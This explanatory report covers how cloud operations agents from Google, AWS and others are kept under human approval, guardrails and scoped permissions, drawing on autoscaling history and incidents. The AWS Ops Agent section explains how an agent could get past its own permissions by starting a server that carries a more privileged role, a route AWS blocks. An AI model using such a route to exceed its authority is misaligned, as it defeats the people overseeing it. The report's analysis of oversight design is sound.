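# Autonomous cloud operations agents and the human approval of infrastructure changes

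## How cloud systems are run and where a person approves changes

Operations agents are AI systems, built on language models, that investigate faults in running computer systems and may also change those systems, for example by restarting a server, undoing a software update, or adding or removing capacity. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and some smaller companies now sell them. The agents take over work from the engineers who keep online services running. Much of that work is deciding quickly whether to change a live system that is already malfunctioning. The main question about these products is which of those decisions a person must still approve before the software acts.

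### Accounts, services and the person on call

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage, databases and networks. A customer's cloud account holds everything the customer rents, the bill for it, and the permissions (identity and access management, or IAM, rules) that determine what each person or program may do. The customer runs one or more services in the account. A service is a program that answers requests over a network, such as a checkout page or the payment system behind it. A large service usually consists of many smaller ones that call each other, so a fault in one often causes problems in another.

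Engineers set a numerical target for each service, called a service-level objective, such as being available 99.99% of the time. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, define an incident as an interval in which a service violates such an objective or credibly threatens to. An on-call engineer must respond to incidents at any hour. At Google, these are site reliability engineers (SREs), software engineers who keep large services running. Google's *Being On-Call* describes the on-call engineer as managing outages and performing or vetting changes to the live system, so approving changes was part of the job long before autonomous agents were introduced.

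A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. Google typically expects an engineer to start working on a problem with a user-facing service within five minutes of the alert. If the service is down and the engineer takes the full five minutes, the outage has used more than a third of the quarter's allowed downtime before work begins.

### One incident, from alert to postmortem

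Suppose an evening release of a payment service contains the bug that Zhao and colleagues use as their example, a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to free some. Payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the added traffic slows everything further. At 2 a.m. the error rate crosses a threshold.

To detect problems, monitoring software compares the error rate with a threshold that a person chose earlier, and pages the on-call engineer if the rate crosses it. The engineer then decides whether the alert is real and whether to declare an incident, which means opening a formal record and assigning roles. *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2017), a Google engineer's account of his first serious incident, describes a case where the warning came from a colleague on another team who had noticed something odd in a few machines. Newson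 declared an incident because he had no reason to believe that the harm was limited to one customer.

Then the engineer investigates, using metrics (measurements over time), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of one request through many services). She mostly looks for what changed, since, as Newson notes, most production problems come from a change. In a teaching exercise at the STAMP Workshop (2026), a meeting on safety analysis, the engineer's rule is to roll back to the previous version if errors correlate with a new one.

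The rule usually works, but it can fail. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its outage of 12 June 2025, which says the faulty code had already passed a region-by-region rollout. The faulty path did not run until a policy change supplied records with blank fields, which the system copied worldwide within seconds, so the change that coincided with the errors was to data rather than code. Google's engineers still found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a kill switch within 40, according to Cyber Security News.

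Next the engineer uses her judgement to choose a mitigation, an action that stops the harm whether or not it fixes the cause. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, describe a closed set of standard mitigations: draining traffic away, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. They judge the response by mean time to mitigation (MTTM), which runs until users are no longer affected, rather than mean time to resolution (MTTR), which runs until the full fix. For the payment service, a restart would free some memory and help until the cache filled again, while a rollback would remove the cause. Google Cloud advises teams to roll back before investigating, though Carlesso and Medrano Llamas warn that even a rollback may be unsafe while the service is receiving new configuration. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site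 Reliability Engineering* recommends matching the risk of the mitigation to the severity of the outage.

Approval has traditionally been hard to see as a separate step, because the engineer who chose the rollback also typed the command. It became visible when a second person took part, as when Newson put his plans to a more experienced colleague and asked, "Does that sound reasonable to you?" When software proposes the action, choosing it and approving it become separate steps. In the simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool, proposes a restart with the details filled in, and the engineer reads the plan and types that it looks good.

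The restart then fails. Gemini CLI finds that this job is the only one failing in its group of machines, which suggests that the fault is in the program or its configuration. In under two minutes, it traces the fault to a recent configuration change. It writes a patch, which the engineer must also review and approve. So a fairly simple incident needs two approvals, and the second takes longer because the engineer has to read a code change, whereas anyone could judge the restart in seconds.

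Before responders can stand down, they have to verify that the service has recovered. A command that returns without an error doesn't show this. For the payment service, Zhao and colleagues would count recovery as complete only when response times are back within the objective and the queues behind the service have returned to an acceptable level. A person has usually decided whether the service has recovered, closed the incident and then written the postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what to change. Newson's postmortem of a subtle bug with limited effects listed nine follow-up actions.

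### Permission, approval and review

Prior approval means a person must accept a specific action before it runs. Under later audit, the action runs immediately and a person may inspect the record or the result afterwards.

Approval and review are both easy to confuse with permission. Permission determines whether an identity can access a resource at all. The engineer's login may let her roll back any payment server, at any hour, for any reason. Approval applies to one action, such as returning these servers to yesterday's version now. Review means examining what happened after the action ran. Having one of the three doesn't guarantee the others. An agent may have permission to delete a database and still have to ask before deleting it. An action that a person has approved will fail if the agent's identity lacks the permission. A complete log of an agent's actions counts as a review only if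 somebody reads it. "Human in the loop" can mean any of these, so a customer learns little from the phrase.

*AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's own practice, describes giving each agent an identity distinct from any person's and access only on demand. A separate setting determines whether the agent must ask before acting. Each action leaves a permanent record under that agent's name. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe one more layer, a policy check that can block an otherwise valid command, such as a global restart during peak traffic. This check is a guardrail, meaning a fixed technical limit that applies regardless of the model's output.

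"Pre-approved" actions are the hardest to classify. If someone decides once that restarts are acceptable, software can then carry them out without anyone reviewing each one first. The person has approved a class of actions rather than a particular restart, so by the definitions above this is later audit inside a guardrail.

The downside of prior approval depends on whether waiting does any harm. When a system receives suspicious new configuration data, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that it keep running on the old configuration until a person approves the new data. Users notice nothing in the meantime. But when payments are failing at 2 a.m., each minute of waiting adds to the damage. Auditing actions afterward avoids this delay, but a wrong action has already done its harm by the time anyone looks, so later audit is much easier to justify when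 the action is easy to undo.

### Autonomic computing

In a keynote address in March 2001, Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, introduced the term "autonomic computing" for computer systems that manage themselves. That October, IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which, as Huebscher and McCann explain, regulates functions such as digestion and pupil size without conscious attention.

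*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), gave the idea its standard form. Each component, such as a server or a database, has a program called an autonomic manager. The manager runs a loop in which it monitors the component, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at every step. In the payment example, the manager would record memory and response times, connect the rise in memory with the evening's release, plan a rollback and reinstall the old version. The shared knowledge would include the history of releases and a map of which service calls which.

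Kephart and Chess work through a similar case, an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after the system installs five new modules, its tests find faulty output in three of them, and it immediately reverts to the old version. Another component then analyzes the logs, identifies the module at fault and sends a ticket to a human developer. The loop has no step at which a person could approve the reversal. People set the goals beforehand and repair the code afterward. Kephart and Chess warned that self-management would reduce human error overall but magnify any mistake people made in specifying the goals.

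They expected the change to be gradual. Automated functions would at first only gather information for administrators, then suggest actions, and eventually make and carry out lower-level decisions themselves as the technology and people's faith in it improved. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) places today's agents in this line of work. Recent designs add an explicit approval step. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage loop: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. At the "approve" stage, a policy determines whether a person must confirm the repair.

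### AIOps, and what a language-model agent adds

AIOps is the use of machine learning on operational data to detect, explain or fix faults in computer systems. The analyst firm Gartner introduced the term in 2016, according to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Before language models, AIOps mostly meant anomaly detection and alert grouping. Anomaly detection replaces a fixed threshold with a model of normal behaviour. This helps when, as Malesevic and Heiser point out in *AI in SRE*, customers use a product so differently that no single threshold suits them all. Alert grouping combines the many alerts that a single fault can cause. The payment bug, for example, might set off alarms in the payment service, the checkout service and the queues between them, and grouping software would present these as one incident.

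These methods had well-known limits. An unusual measurement does not always mean that users are affected; Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of a feature launch that looks like a failure. Zhang and colleagues add that the older models needed elaborate data preparation, performed one task at a time, and got worse when the system they monitored changed even slightly. Most work on repair stopped at routing the incident to a team or recommending a solution. Some systems did act, but only within narrow limits. Narya, for example, predicts problems with virtual machines and takes preventive action from a small fixed set. It has fifteen months of measured results in production, and Zhao and colleagues found no comparable evidence for any other system in the literature they reviewed.

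According to Zhao and colleagues, agents differ from older pipelines because they choose each step based on what they have found so far. An older pipeline follows the same path for every incident. An agent that detects slow responses can pull the traces, then check recent deployments if several services could still be the cause, and stop and call a person if it has no more evidence to follow.

In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes asking Claude to investigate rising errors on one of the company's models on New Year's Eve. Claude found a crash in the image-processing code. It also found that each failing request carried exactly 22 images and that the requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 with the same email template. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary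 bug.

Palcuie is much less happy with Claude's ability to identify causes. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for each new word. When they lose that cache, work piles up, and the graph shows requests and errors rising together. Claude interprets this every time as a surge in demand and recommends more servers, when the cache needs repair. An engineer who has seen the pattern before would reject the proposal, but Palcuie thinks a new colleague would probably be swayed by it. Prior approval therefore catches such mistakes only if the approver knows the system well enough, and he worries that engineers will stop acquiring that knowledge once their role in routine incidents is just to approve proposals.

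Being able to investigate a problem doesn't authorize an agent to change anything. In Zhao and colleagues' formal model of this separation, the agent's decision *d* at each moment may be a query, a test, an action, a call for help or a stop. If *d* is an action, it must belong to a set *A* of actions that need no new human decision. More evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it can't enlarge *A*. In their audit of 22 language-model systems from the research literature, 14 only gave advice and six investigated without being able to change anything. The other two could act on their own within set limits, but neither had a controlled measurement of its results in production.

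### Google's levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide the work of an incident into five functions and define each level of autonomy by which of them software performs.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Execution | Directing a multi-step response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
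| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The original table labels the approval column "Mitigate". It also conflicts with the written definition of L0, which assigns every activity to people, while the table assigns monitoring to software.

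L2 and L3 differ only in whether a person approves the change beforehand or audits it afterward. In the payment service example, the agent at L1 reports that the evening's release is the likely cause, and the engineer performs the rollback. At L2 the agent prepares the rollback and waits for her to accept it. At L3 it rolls back by itself, and she may get a notification. The diagnosis and the command could be identical at L2 and L3.

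Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider that step critical and require high precision and strong safety controls before an agent takes it. L3 also covers only specific, well-defined situations. If the rollback failed and the incident needed several actions, a person would take over. An L4 system would instead try another mitigation, reverse any that made matters worse, and continue until the service was stable.

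A level describes an agent's authority over a kind of action, so one product can operate at two levels. Google's AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent that normally acts alone can also fall back to L2, where it has to ask for approval, because a safety check has failed.

Zhao and colleagues also use a scale from L0 to L4, but their levels differ from Google's. Their L3 systems still need a person to authorise each action, which makes them L2 on Google's scale. Their L4 covers reversible actions that somebody has approved in advance as a class, and much of that would be Google's L3.

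## Google Autopilot and automatic scaling: resource decisions that no longer need approval

Operators stopped approving individual changes to a running service's computing capacity years ago. Software now adjusts it many times a day, which is rated L3 on Google's scale. This is the best precedent for letting agents repair systems without asking, so it matters why people were willing to give up approval here and whether the same reasons hold for an outage.

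### Horizontal scaling

A service usually runs as several identical copies that share the traffic. Horizontal scaling changes the number of copies. Vertical scaling changes how much memory or processor time each copy may use. Kubernetes, open-source software that many companies use to run programs across groups of machines, has a horizontal autoscaler built in. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it compares the measured load with a target every 15 seconds by default and applies one rule:

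desired copies = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

Suppose the payment service runs 4 copies, and its owner has set target processor use at 60% of the capacity each copy reserves. If rising traffic pushes average use to 90%, the rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so Kubernetes adds two copies, which brings the average back to about 60%. If the average later falls to 35%, the rule gives 3.5, which Kubernetes rounds up to 4. Kubernetes ignores differences of less than 10% from the target. Otherwise, with six copies running, an average of 63% would start a seventh.

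An approver would have nothing to judge here except whether the measurement is right. People decide earlier, when they choose the measurement, its target, and the minimum and maximum number of copies. The maximum matters most when something is broken. Google's *Managing Load* describes a bug that makes a program use processor time without doing work, so the autoscaler keeps adding copies until it has used the whole quota. In another case, a service that the program depends on fails and requests get stuck. Adding copies then sends more traffic to the failed service, which can keep it from recovering.

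Delays keep the number of machines or copies from swinging back and forth. Google's cloud can ignore a new machine's measurements for a cool-down period, until the machine is healthy. Kubernetes adds copies at once, but before removing any it uses the highest of its own recommendations from the past five minutes. It is deliberately slower to remove copies because having too few means dropped traffic, while extras only increase the bill. An owner can also limit removals to, say, 10% of the copies per minute, or forbid them. Google also advises having a kill switch and making sure that on-call engineers know how to use it.

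Scaling steps are thus pre-approved, and this is now common. Datadog, a monitoring company, found in its 2025 *State of Containers and Serverless* that over 64% of its customers who run Kubernetes use the horizontal autoscaler, and 47% of those customers use it in every cluster.

### How Autopilot sets limits

Google went further and automated the vertical decision, which is harder. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that does this on the company's internal machines. A program, which Google calls a job, runs as a set of identical tasks, each with a limit on memory and processor time. A task that exceeds its processor limit may slow down, and one that exceeds its memory limit may stop running, which is called an out-of-memory failure. Job owners ask for more than they need, even though Google charges them for what they reserve. The unused share of the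 limit is called slack.

Autopilot's simpler method sets limits from statistics on past use. For memory, it records each task's peak in every five-minute window, and each peak's weight halves every 48 hours. Most large jobs get a limit at the 98th percentile of this weighted record. Small jobs get the recent maximum because losing a task disrupts them more. Autopilot then adds a safety margin of 10–15% and uses the highest recommendation from the past hour.

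Autopilot weights its percentiles by load as well as time. If a job uses 1 unit for nine periods and 10 units in the tenth, its 90th percentile by time is 1, but a limit of 1 would leave 9 of the 19 units of load above the limit. The load-weighted 90th percentile is 10.

The second method uses machine learning, though of a modest kind. It runs many small models that differ in how fast they discount old data and how large a margin they add. Each model tries every possible limit *L* and picks the one with the lowest cost:

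cost(*L*) = *w*₁ × (samples above *L*) + *w*₂ × (samples below *L*) + *w*₃ × (1 if *L* is a change, otherwise 0)

The weights roughly represent the monetary cost of business lost to slow responses, idle machines, and the disruption when a resized task no longer fits on its machine. For each job, Autopilot uses the model that would have cost least so far, with a penalty for switching models. Unlike most learning systems, it can calculate what nearly every other limit would have cost once the measurements are in, including limits it never tried.

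### The results

Owners of large production jobs had to consent to using Autopilot, so Rzadca and colleagues could not assign those jobs to it at random. Instead, they compared four groups of 5,000 jobs each. A hard memory limit kills a task as soon as the task exceeds it, while a soft limit does so only if the machine is running short of memory. Autopilot always uses soft limits, so jobs with manual soft limits are the fairer comparison.

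| | Manual, hard limits | Manual, soft limits | Autopilot, statistics | Autopilot, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slack | 60% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Out-of-memory failures per task per day | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Job-days with serious failures | 807 | 994 | 131 | 98 |

The tenfold improvement that Google advertised is in serious job-days, meaning days on which at least five of a job's tasks, or a seventh of them if that is more, ran out of memory. The machine-learning version reduced ordinary failures by only about a third compared with manual soft limits. The designers intended this, accepting an occasional failure in jobs that can easily lose a task in return for less waste.

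Comparing Autopilot jobs with manually managed ones could overstate Autopilot's benefits, because jobs it handled badly might have stayed manual. To check, Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% to 20%, and wasted memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Job-days with any out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Nearly all these jobs had used hard limits before, so the change to soft limits probably explains some of the drop in failures.

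Autopilot also changes limits too often for people to approve each change. Owners of 10,000 manually managed jobs changed their limits 334 times in a month. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often per job, or roughly 100,000 times a month for the same number of jobs. Rzadca and colleagues estimate that a manual resize takes half an hour of work, including the review, so 100,000 of them would take about 50,000 hours.

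### Winning over the engineers

Getting Autopilot adopted took staged testing as well as good results. Its developers first ran each new method on recorded data, then in dry runs, where it logged recommendations without acting on them. Next, they let it control real resource limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster (a group of roughly 10,000 machines). If it failed completely, traffic would move to other clusters. They then extended it cluster by cluster, with hours between steps.

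The standard dashboard showed the limits Autopilot would have set even for jobs that did not use it, so owners could compare them with their own through a busy week or a new release. The developers also kept the models simple enough that a limit could be explained to the job's owner.

Google then enrolled all new jobs and all existing small ones in Autopilot by default, with notice and a way to opt out, and met "practically no user backlash". Teams with better signals than past usage could plug in their own methods, and within three months these managed 13% of the fleet's resources. By the time of the paper, Autopilot jobs made up over 48% of Google's usage. Trust remained a little fragile. One group blamed Autopilot for repeated out-of-memory failures and took weeks to discover that a bug in its own program was causing them.

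### Vertical scaling since 2020

Organizations outside Google have been slower to automate vertical scaling. The designers of Kubernetes' vertical autoscaler modelled it on Autopilot's statistical method. According to *VERA* (2026), it keeps eight days of history and recommends the 90th percentile of memory use plus 15%. Yet under 1% of organizations used it at the end of 2023, according to Cloud Native Now's *Datadog Report Details Increased Adoption of Containers*. One likely reason is that changing the memory allocation meant deleting the running copy and starting another.

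That obstacle is going away. Kubernetes (2025) made resizing running programs, often without a restart, a stable feature in December, and Kubernetes (2026) extended it in April to groups of programs that share one allocation of resources. Resizing still suits some work badly, such as the large scientific computations that *VERA* deals with. Their parts depend on each other, and one out-of-memory failure can end the whole run and lose all progress since the last saved state. The waste also persists. Datadog found that most workloads use less than half the memory and less than a quarter of the processor capacity they request.

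Language-model agents now propose the settings that control autoscaling. Datadog sells one that drafts an autoscaling policy as a code change, which engineers review and merge.

### Oracle's Autonomous Database

Oracle's Autonomous Database, an early product sold as self-managing, automates less than its name suggests. Oracle patches, upgrades and monitors the database and backs it up daily, but customers must request scaling and recovery, choose which backup to restore, monitor the performance of their own queries, control access and use the audit records.

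According to Oracle's *Use Auto Scaling*, the customer sets a processor count, but by default the database can use up to three times that amount without a further request. Automatic storage growth is off by default. The customer still chooses which backup to restore, which seems right, since restoring an old copy can discard everything written after it.

### Why approval could go

Four conditions made it possible for people to stop approving each step. The autoscaler's action is narrow, since it changes a number and can't edit code. Its target is measurable, so software can calculate whether action is needed and whether it worked. Its changes can be reversed quickly, and a copy added by mistake can be removed in minutes. Finally, hard limits cap the cost if everything else fails. A cost-cutting agent might buy capacity on a long contract, which wouldn't meet these conditions because the purchase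 can't be reversed quickly.

These conditions are weaker in practice than they sound. According to Slack, network trouble on 4 January 2021 left its web servers waiting for replies, so their processor use fell. The autoscaler responded by removing servers during the outage, including some that engineers were logged into. Then the share of busy worker threads, a second measure the autoscaler used, rose sharply, and the system tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. This overwhelmed the service that prepares new servers. The half-built servers counted towards the preset maximum, so the limit hindered recovery, although it was meant to contain damage.

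The measurement was accurate, but low processor use no longer meant low demand. Park (2026), in *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, reproduced the effect by injecting faults into test servers and calculating what an autoscaler would do. Network delays would have led to 16.7% too little capacity on some of the larger machines. A stalled disk would have led to over 140% too much capacity on one machine type when the target load was 85%. The excess was only around 20% when the target was 50%, so keeping spare capacity gives some protection against misleading measurements.

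A narrow action can also have wide effects. Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2021) traced a regional outage of nearly seven hours to an automated increase in one service's capacity, which set off a surge of connections from other systems. AWS switched off that scaling until it had fixed the underlying faults. Slack's engineers disabled server removal during their outage and promised to review the settings. Neither company reported returning to step-by-step approval, and approval probably wouldn't have helped AWS, because nobody there had seen the behaviour before.

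### Incident repair under the same conditions

Some repairs already run without human approval. Adding capacity, one of the standard mitigations Google's engineers use, is ordinary autoscaling. Google also describes software that automatically restarts unhealthy machines and a load balancer that automatically drains traffic from failed clusters. Rollback often seems suitable for automation too, at least for a single service whose previous version is intact. Choosing which of these repairs to use is harder to automate.

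Rzadca and colleagues describe a failure similar to the payment bug. A new release leaked memory, and at about 17:30 the monitoring system began paging engineers as tasks died. The on-call engineer did not manage to raise the memory limit until 19:30. Autopilot, which was only running in simulation for that job, would probably have raised it in time to prevent the failures, giving engineers time to find the leak and roll back the release. But Autopilot could not distinguish a leak from growing demand. Most engineers in an internal survey preferred hard limits for manually managed jobs, and engineers do discover leaks sooner when tasks die promptly.

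Incident repair mainly lacks the kind of measurable target that scaling has. In scaling, an agent can calculate the action from the measured load. In incident repair, an error rate of 5% shows that something is wrong, and later readings show whether it has improved, but the right repair could be a restart, a rollback or a code patch. An agent can therefore choose the wrong one, as Claude did at Anthropic when it habitually proposed more servers after a cache had failed. Adding servers was the wrong repair even though it is narrow, reversible and easy to cap.

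Experience also accumulates more slowly with incident repair. Autopilot could score almost every resource limit it had not chosen, on thousands of jobs, every few minutes. After a rollback, nobody learns what a restart would have done, and the next incident may have a different cause. Some repairs are also easier to reverse or keep within hard limits than others. An operator can confine restarts to one service and a few machines at a time, but undoing a bad patch doesn't restore the records it has already corrupted.

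## AWS Ops Agent: every change needs approval, and some are refused even with it

AWS Ops Agent, which Amazon Web Services sells for investigating and repairing faults in a customer's AWS account, needs a person's approval before every change, and it refuses some changes even with approval. An autoscaler in the same account, by contrast, can add and remove servers without approval. The agent can start investigating by itself when an alarm goes off, but because every repair needs approval, whether trivial or serious, it is at most an L2 system on Google's scale.

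### From a read-only preview to the first changes

AWS announced a public preview of the agent, under the name DevOps Agent, at its re:Invent conference in December 2025, SecurityWeek reported. The preview version investigated incidents and recommended mitigations but couldn't change a customer's resources. AWS advised customers to grant it only read-only permissions. When AWS made the agent generally available on 31 March 2026, people still had to carry out every repair themselves.

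That changed over the summer, according to AWS's *What's new*, a dated list of changes to the product. In late July AWS let the agent write and run its own code during investigations. The code runs in an isolated virtual machine, and AWS restricts its calls to read-only operations, so a destructive command fails even if the model writes one. On 25 August AWS introduced directed actions, operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but customers have to switch on those that create or modify resources.

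AWS later renamed the product from DevOps Agent to Ops Agent, probably during re:Invent 2026. Its round-up for November 2026 still used the old name, but its product page used the new one by 4 December, the day the conference ended. Besides responding to incidents, the product now reviews code changes before release, and AWS has previews of specialist versions for networking and for cloud costs.

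### The speed and accuracy figures

AWS advertises up to 75% lower MTTR and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. It doesn't state on its product pages how many incidents these figures are based on or who judged whether a diagnosis was correct. AWS also publishes two customer cases with numbers, and both compare the agent's time with an estimate of how long people would have taken.

The online Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated two hours without it. AWS calls this a 77% improvement in mean time to resolution (MTTR), although the figure comes from one incident rather than an average of several. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, traced a fault in 20 to 30 minutes instead of the one to two hours it would have taken manually. AWS reports this as a 75% reduction, but the reduction could be anywhere from 50% (30 minutes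 instead of an hour) to 83% (20 minutes instead of two hours). Zenchef's figure also covers only the investigation, not the full resolution, because an engineer still had to correct the code afterward.

In both cases the agent contributed the diagnosis. The university's 28 minutes include the time its staff took to choose a repair and make it. An agent can therefore save much of the time in an incident while people still control every change, which weakens the argument that approval is what holds these products back.

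Even if the advertised 94% accuracy held everywhere, a team with 50 incidents a month would get about three wrong diagnoses, each with a plausible plan that the approver would have to catch. There is also some reason to doubt that it held everywhere in the spring. On 28 May, two months after general availability, AWS announced that the agent's log queries now covered the dates the user had asked for and that its time-zone conversions handled day boundaries correctly. An agent that reads the wrong day's logs can easily misdiagnose an incident. Since June, customers have been able to record whether each diagnosis was accurate, and a large set of those records would be much better evidence than the advertised figure.

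### How a directed action runs

Takayama (2026) tested the new feature three days after its release and wrote about it in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, on the technical blog of Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy. Before the agent can change anything, a customer has to register a role for the account (a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily) and turn on agent actions in the settings.

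The role sets the upper limit on what the agent can do in that account. Customers can write the role's permissions themselves or attach a ready-made AWS policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. This policy allows every operation on every resource, including deleting a database, except in nine services that manage identities, accounts and shared access. Even in those services, it allows eight minor operations, such as listing the account's regions. Takayama found the policy rather broad, given how carefully AWS had controlled the agent's permission to read.

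Someone first asks the agent for a change, either in chat or by telling it to carry out the mitigation plan from an investigation. According to AWS, the agent then proposes the exact operation, the resource it will affect and the steps for undoing it, and pauses. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes the message that resumes the agent, which identifies the paused operation and gives the decision as APPROVED or REJECTED.

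After an approval, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second set of permissions, called a session policy, that covers only the approved operation and resource. The agent can do only what the role and the session policy both allow. It also can't put just anything into a session policy, because it must draw on a list of supported operations that AWS maintains. A change therefore has to pass three conditions at once:

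change runs = allowed by the customer's role **and** on AWS's list **and** approved by a person

The credentials make the approval much stronger than a question in a chat window. Suppose an engineer approves a new route for network traffic, and the agent then misreads a log entry and tries to resize a database as well. The attempt fails because the credentials don't cover databases, whereas an agent with broad standing permissions could make the change. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues' model, the set of changes the agent may make without a new human decision is empty.

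AWS gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as example button labels but doesn't define "broader", which leaves some doubt about whether every change needs its own approval. If "broader" covers similar operations later in the same task, the person is approving a small class of actions in advance, and those after the first run without separate approval. Takayama saw a button labelled just "Approve".

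AWS says the agent checks that an action is safe before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem has gone. These checks are useful, but the same agent chose the repair, so an engineer would be wise to look at the error rate too. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, attributes each approval and action to the operator who approved it, so a customer investigating a bad repair will see who accepted it. That gives operators a good reason to read a proposal before approving it. Google, by contrast, records an agent's actions under the agent's own name.

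The mechanism has had at least one fault. On 14 October, AWS published a template for setting up the role correctly so that directed actions would "no longer fail at credential time". Such a failure stops an approved repair, which is annoying during an outage, but it leaves the agent with less power than intended.

### One repair that ran and one that AWS blocked

Takayama used a demonstration kit from AWS that lets a user break a small application in known ways. In one scenario, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that allowed the application to reach its database. Connections failed, and the agent investigated and produced a plan to restore the rule. It couldn't carry out the plan when Takayama asked, because adding an inbound firewall rule was not on AWS's list of supported operations, even though the ready-made role allowed it.

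The other scenario involved a NAT gateway, which lets machines on a private network reach the internet. The machines need a route, a table entry that directs their traffic to the gateway. The agent planned to create one, and this operation was on the list. It asked for approval, Takayama pressed the button, and the agent created the route. The AWS console showed the new entry, and the application recovered.

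Each of the two planted faults was a single missing entry in a network's configuration, and both came from AWS's own kit. Faults with such clear answers are weak evidence of how well the agent diagnoses real outages, but better evidence of the limits on its repairs. The same agent worked at L2 for the route but at L1 for the firewall, where a person had to make the change by hand.

AWS gives no reason for leaving the firewall operation out. A careless firewall rule can expose a database to the whole internet, which would explain some caution, although a wrong route can also do harm by misdirecting traffic. AWS may have added the operation since August. Customers should check the list before relying on the agent, because otherwise an on-call engineer may discover during an incident that the agent can diagnose the problem but she has to make the repair herself.

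### What the agent refuses after approval

The agent cannot perform some operations, even when the role allows them and the operator approves them. Takayama lists these operations with the reasons AWS gives.

| Refused operation | Examples | AWS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting resources | Servers, storage buckets, database tables, functions, stacks (groups of resources created together) | Operators should delete things themselves, with their own credentials |
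| Changing permissions boundaries | Setting or removing the boundary on a role | Boundaries constrain the agent, so the agent shouldn't be able to alter them |
| Passing a role to a service | Starting a server or creating a function that carries a role | The service could then do things that the agent may not |

The last of these is the least obvious. A server in AWS can have a role, and any program on the server can use that role's permissions. Suppose the agent isn't allowed to read the payroll database, but a role exists that is. If the agent could start a server with that role and run a program there, it could get the payroll data without exceeding its own permissions. An approver could easily miss this, because the request would look like an ordinary one for another server.

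The refusal to change boundaries or pass roles adds little for customers who use the ready-made role, since that role already excludes the identity service to which both operations belong. It protects customers who write a broader role of their own. The ready-made role does allow deletion, so only AWS's own limits prevent the agent from deleting a table when a tired approver says yes. A person can still delete the table, but has to log in, find it and give the command, and may notice on the way that it's the wrong one. Automation at Amazon has caused outages by deleting things that were still needed, so the extra effort seems justified.

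The refusals are a fairly minor limitation in the incidents for which AWS designed the product. Its examples of mitigations include rolling back a code change, raising a limit on requests and giving a database more write capacity, and none of its examples requires a deletion. Adding servers could be harder, because production servers often have a role that lets them reach a database or a storage bucket, and the agent can't directly start a server with a role. It would have to raise the number of servers in an autoscaler's settings instead, if AWS's list includes that operation.

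The ban on deletion may also stop the agent from undoing a repair. The natural way to reverse a newly created route is to delete it. AWS's examples of deletion don't include routes, so it isn't clear whether the agent could delete one or would leave that to the operator. If it can't, a person would have to carry out the rollback steps in its proposal, and the engineer should know that before approving.

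A ban on deletion doesn't prevent every kind of destruction. An agent could still cut a database's capacity until requests fail, or overwrite a working configuration with a bad one. Preventing such changes still depends on the approver. The wording that Takayama quotes also applies specifically to operations that the agent calls through AWS's own API. According to AWS, customers can connect up to 500 outside tools. Some of these may be able to delete things in other companies' systems. AWS lets customers decide what the agent may do with each tool, so the customer's settings matter most there.

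### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to keep agents within set rules. It is separate from Ops Agent and meant for agents of all kinds. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that Greenlight addresses the problem of agents spending their time waiting because companies have people review important decisions.

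Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in his re:Invent keynote that an agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. His argument holds for long chains of unsupervised work, but incident repairs are usually short. At the same error rate, an agent would get through ten changes without a mistake 99% of the time. In an outage, the bigger danger is a wrong diagnosis at the start, which makes every later step wrong.

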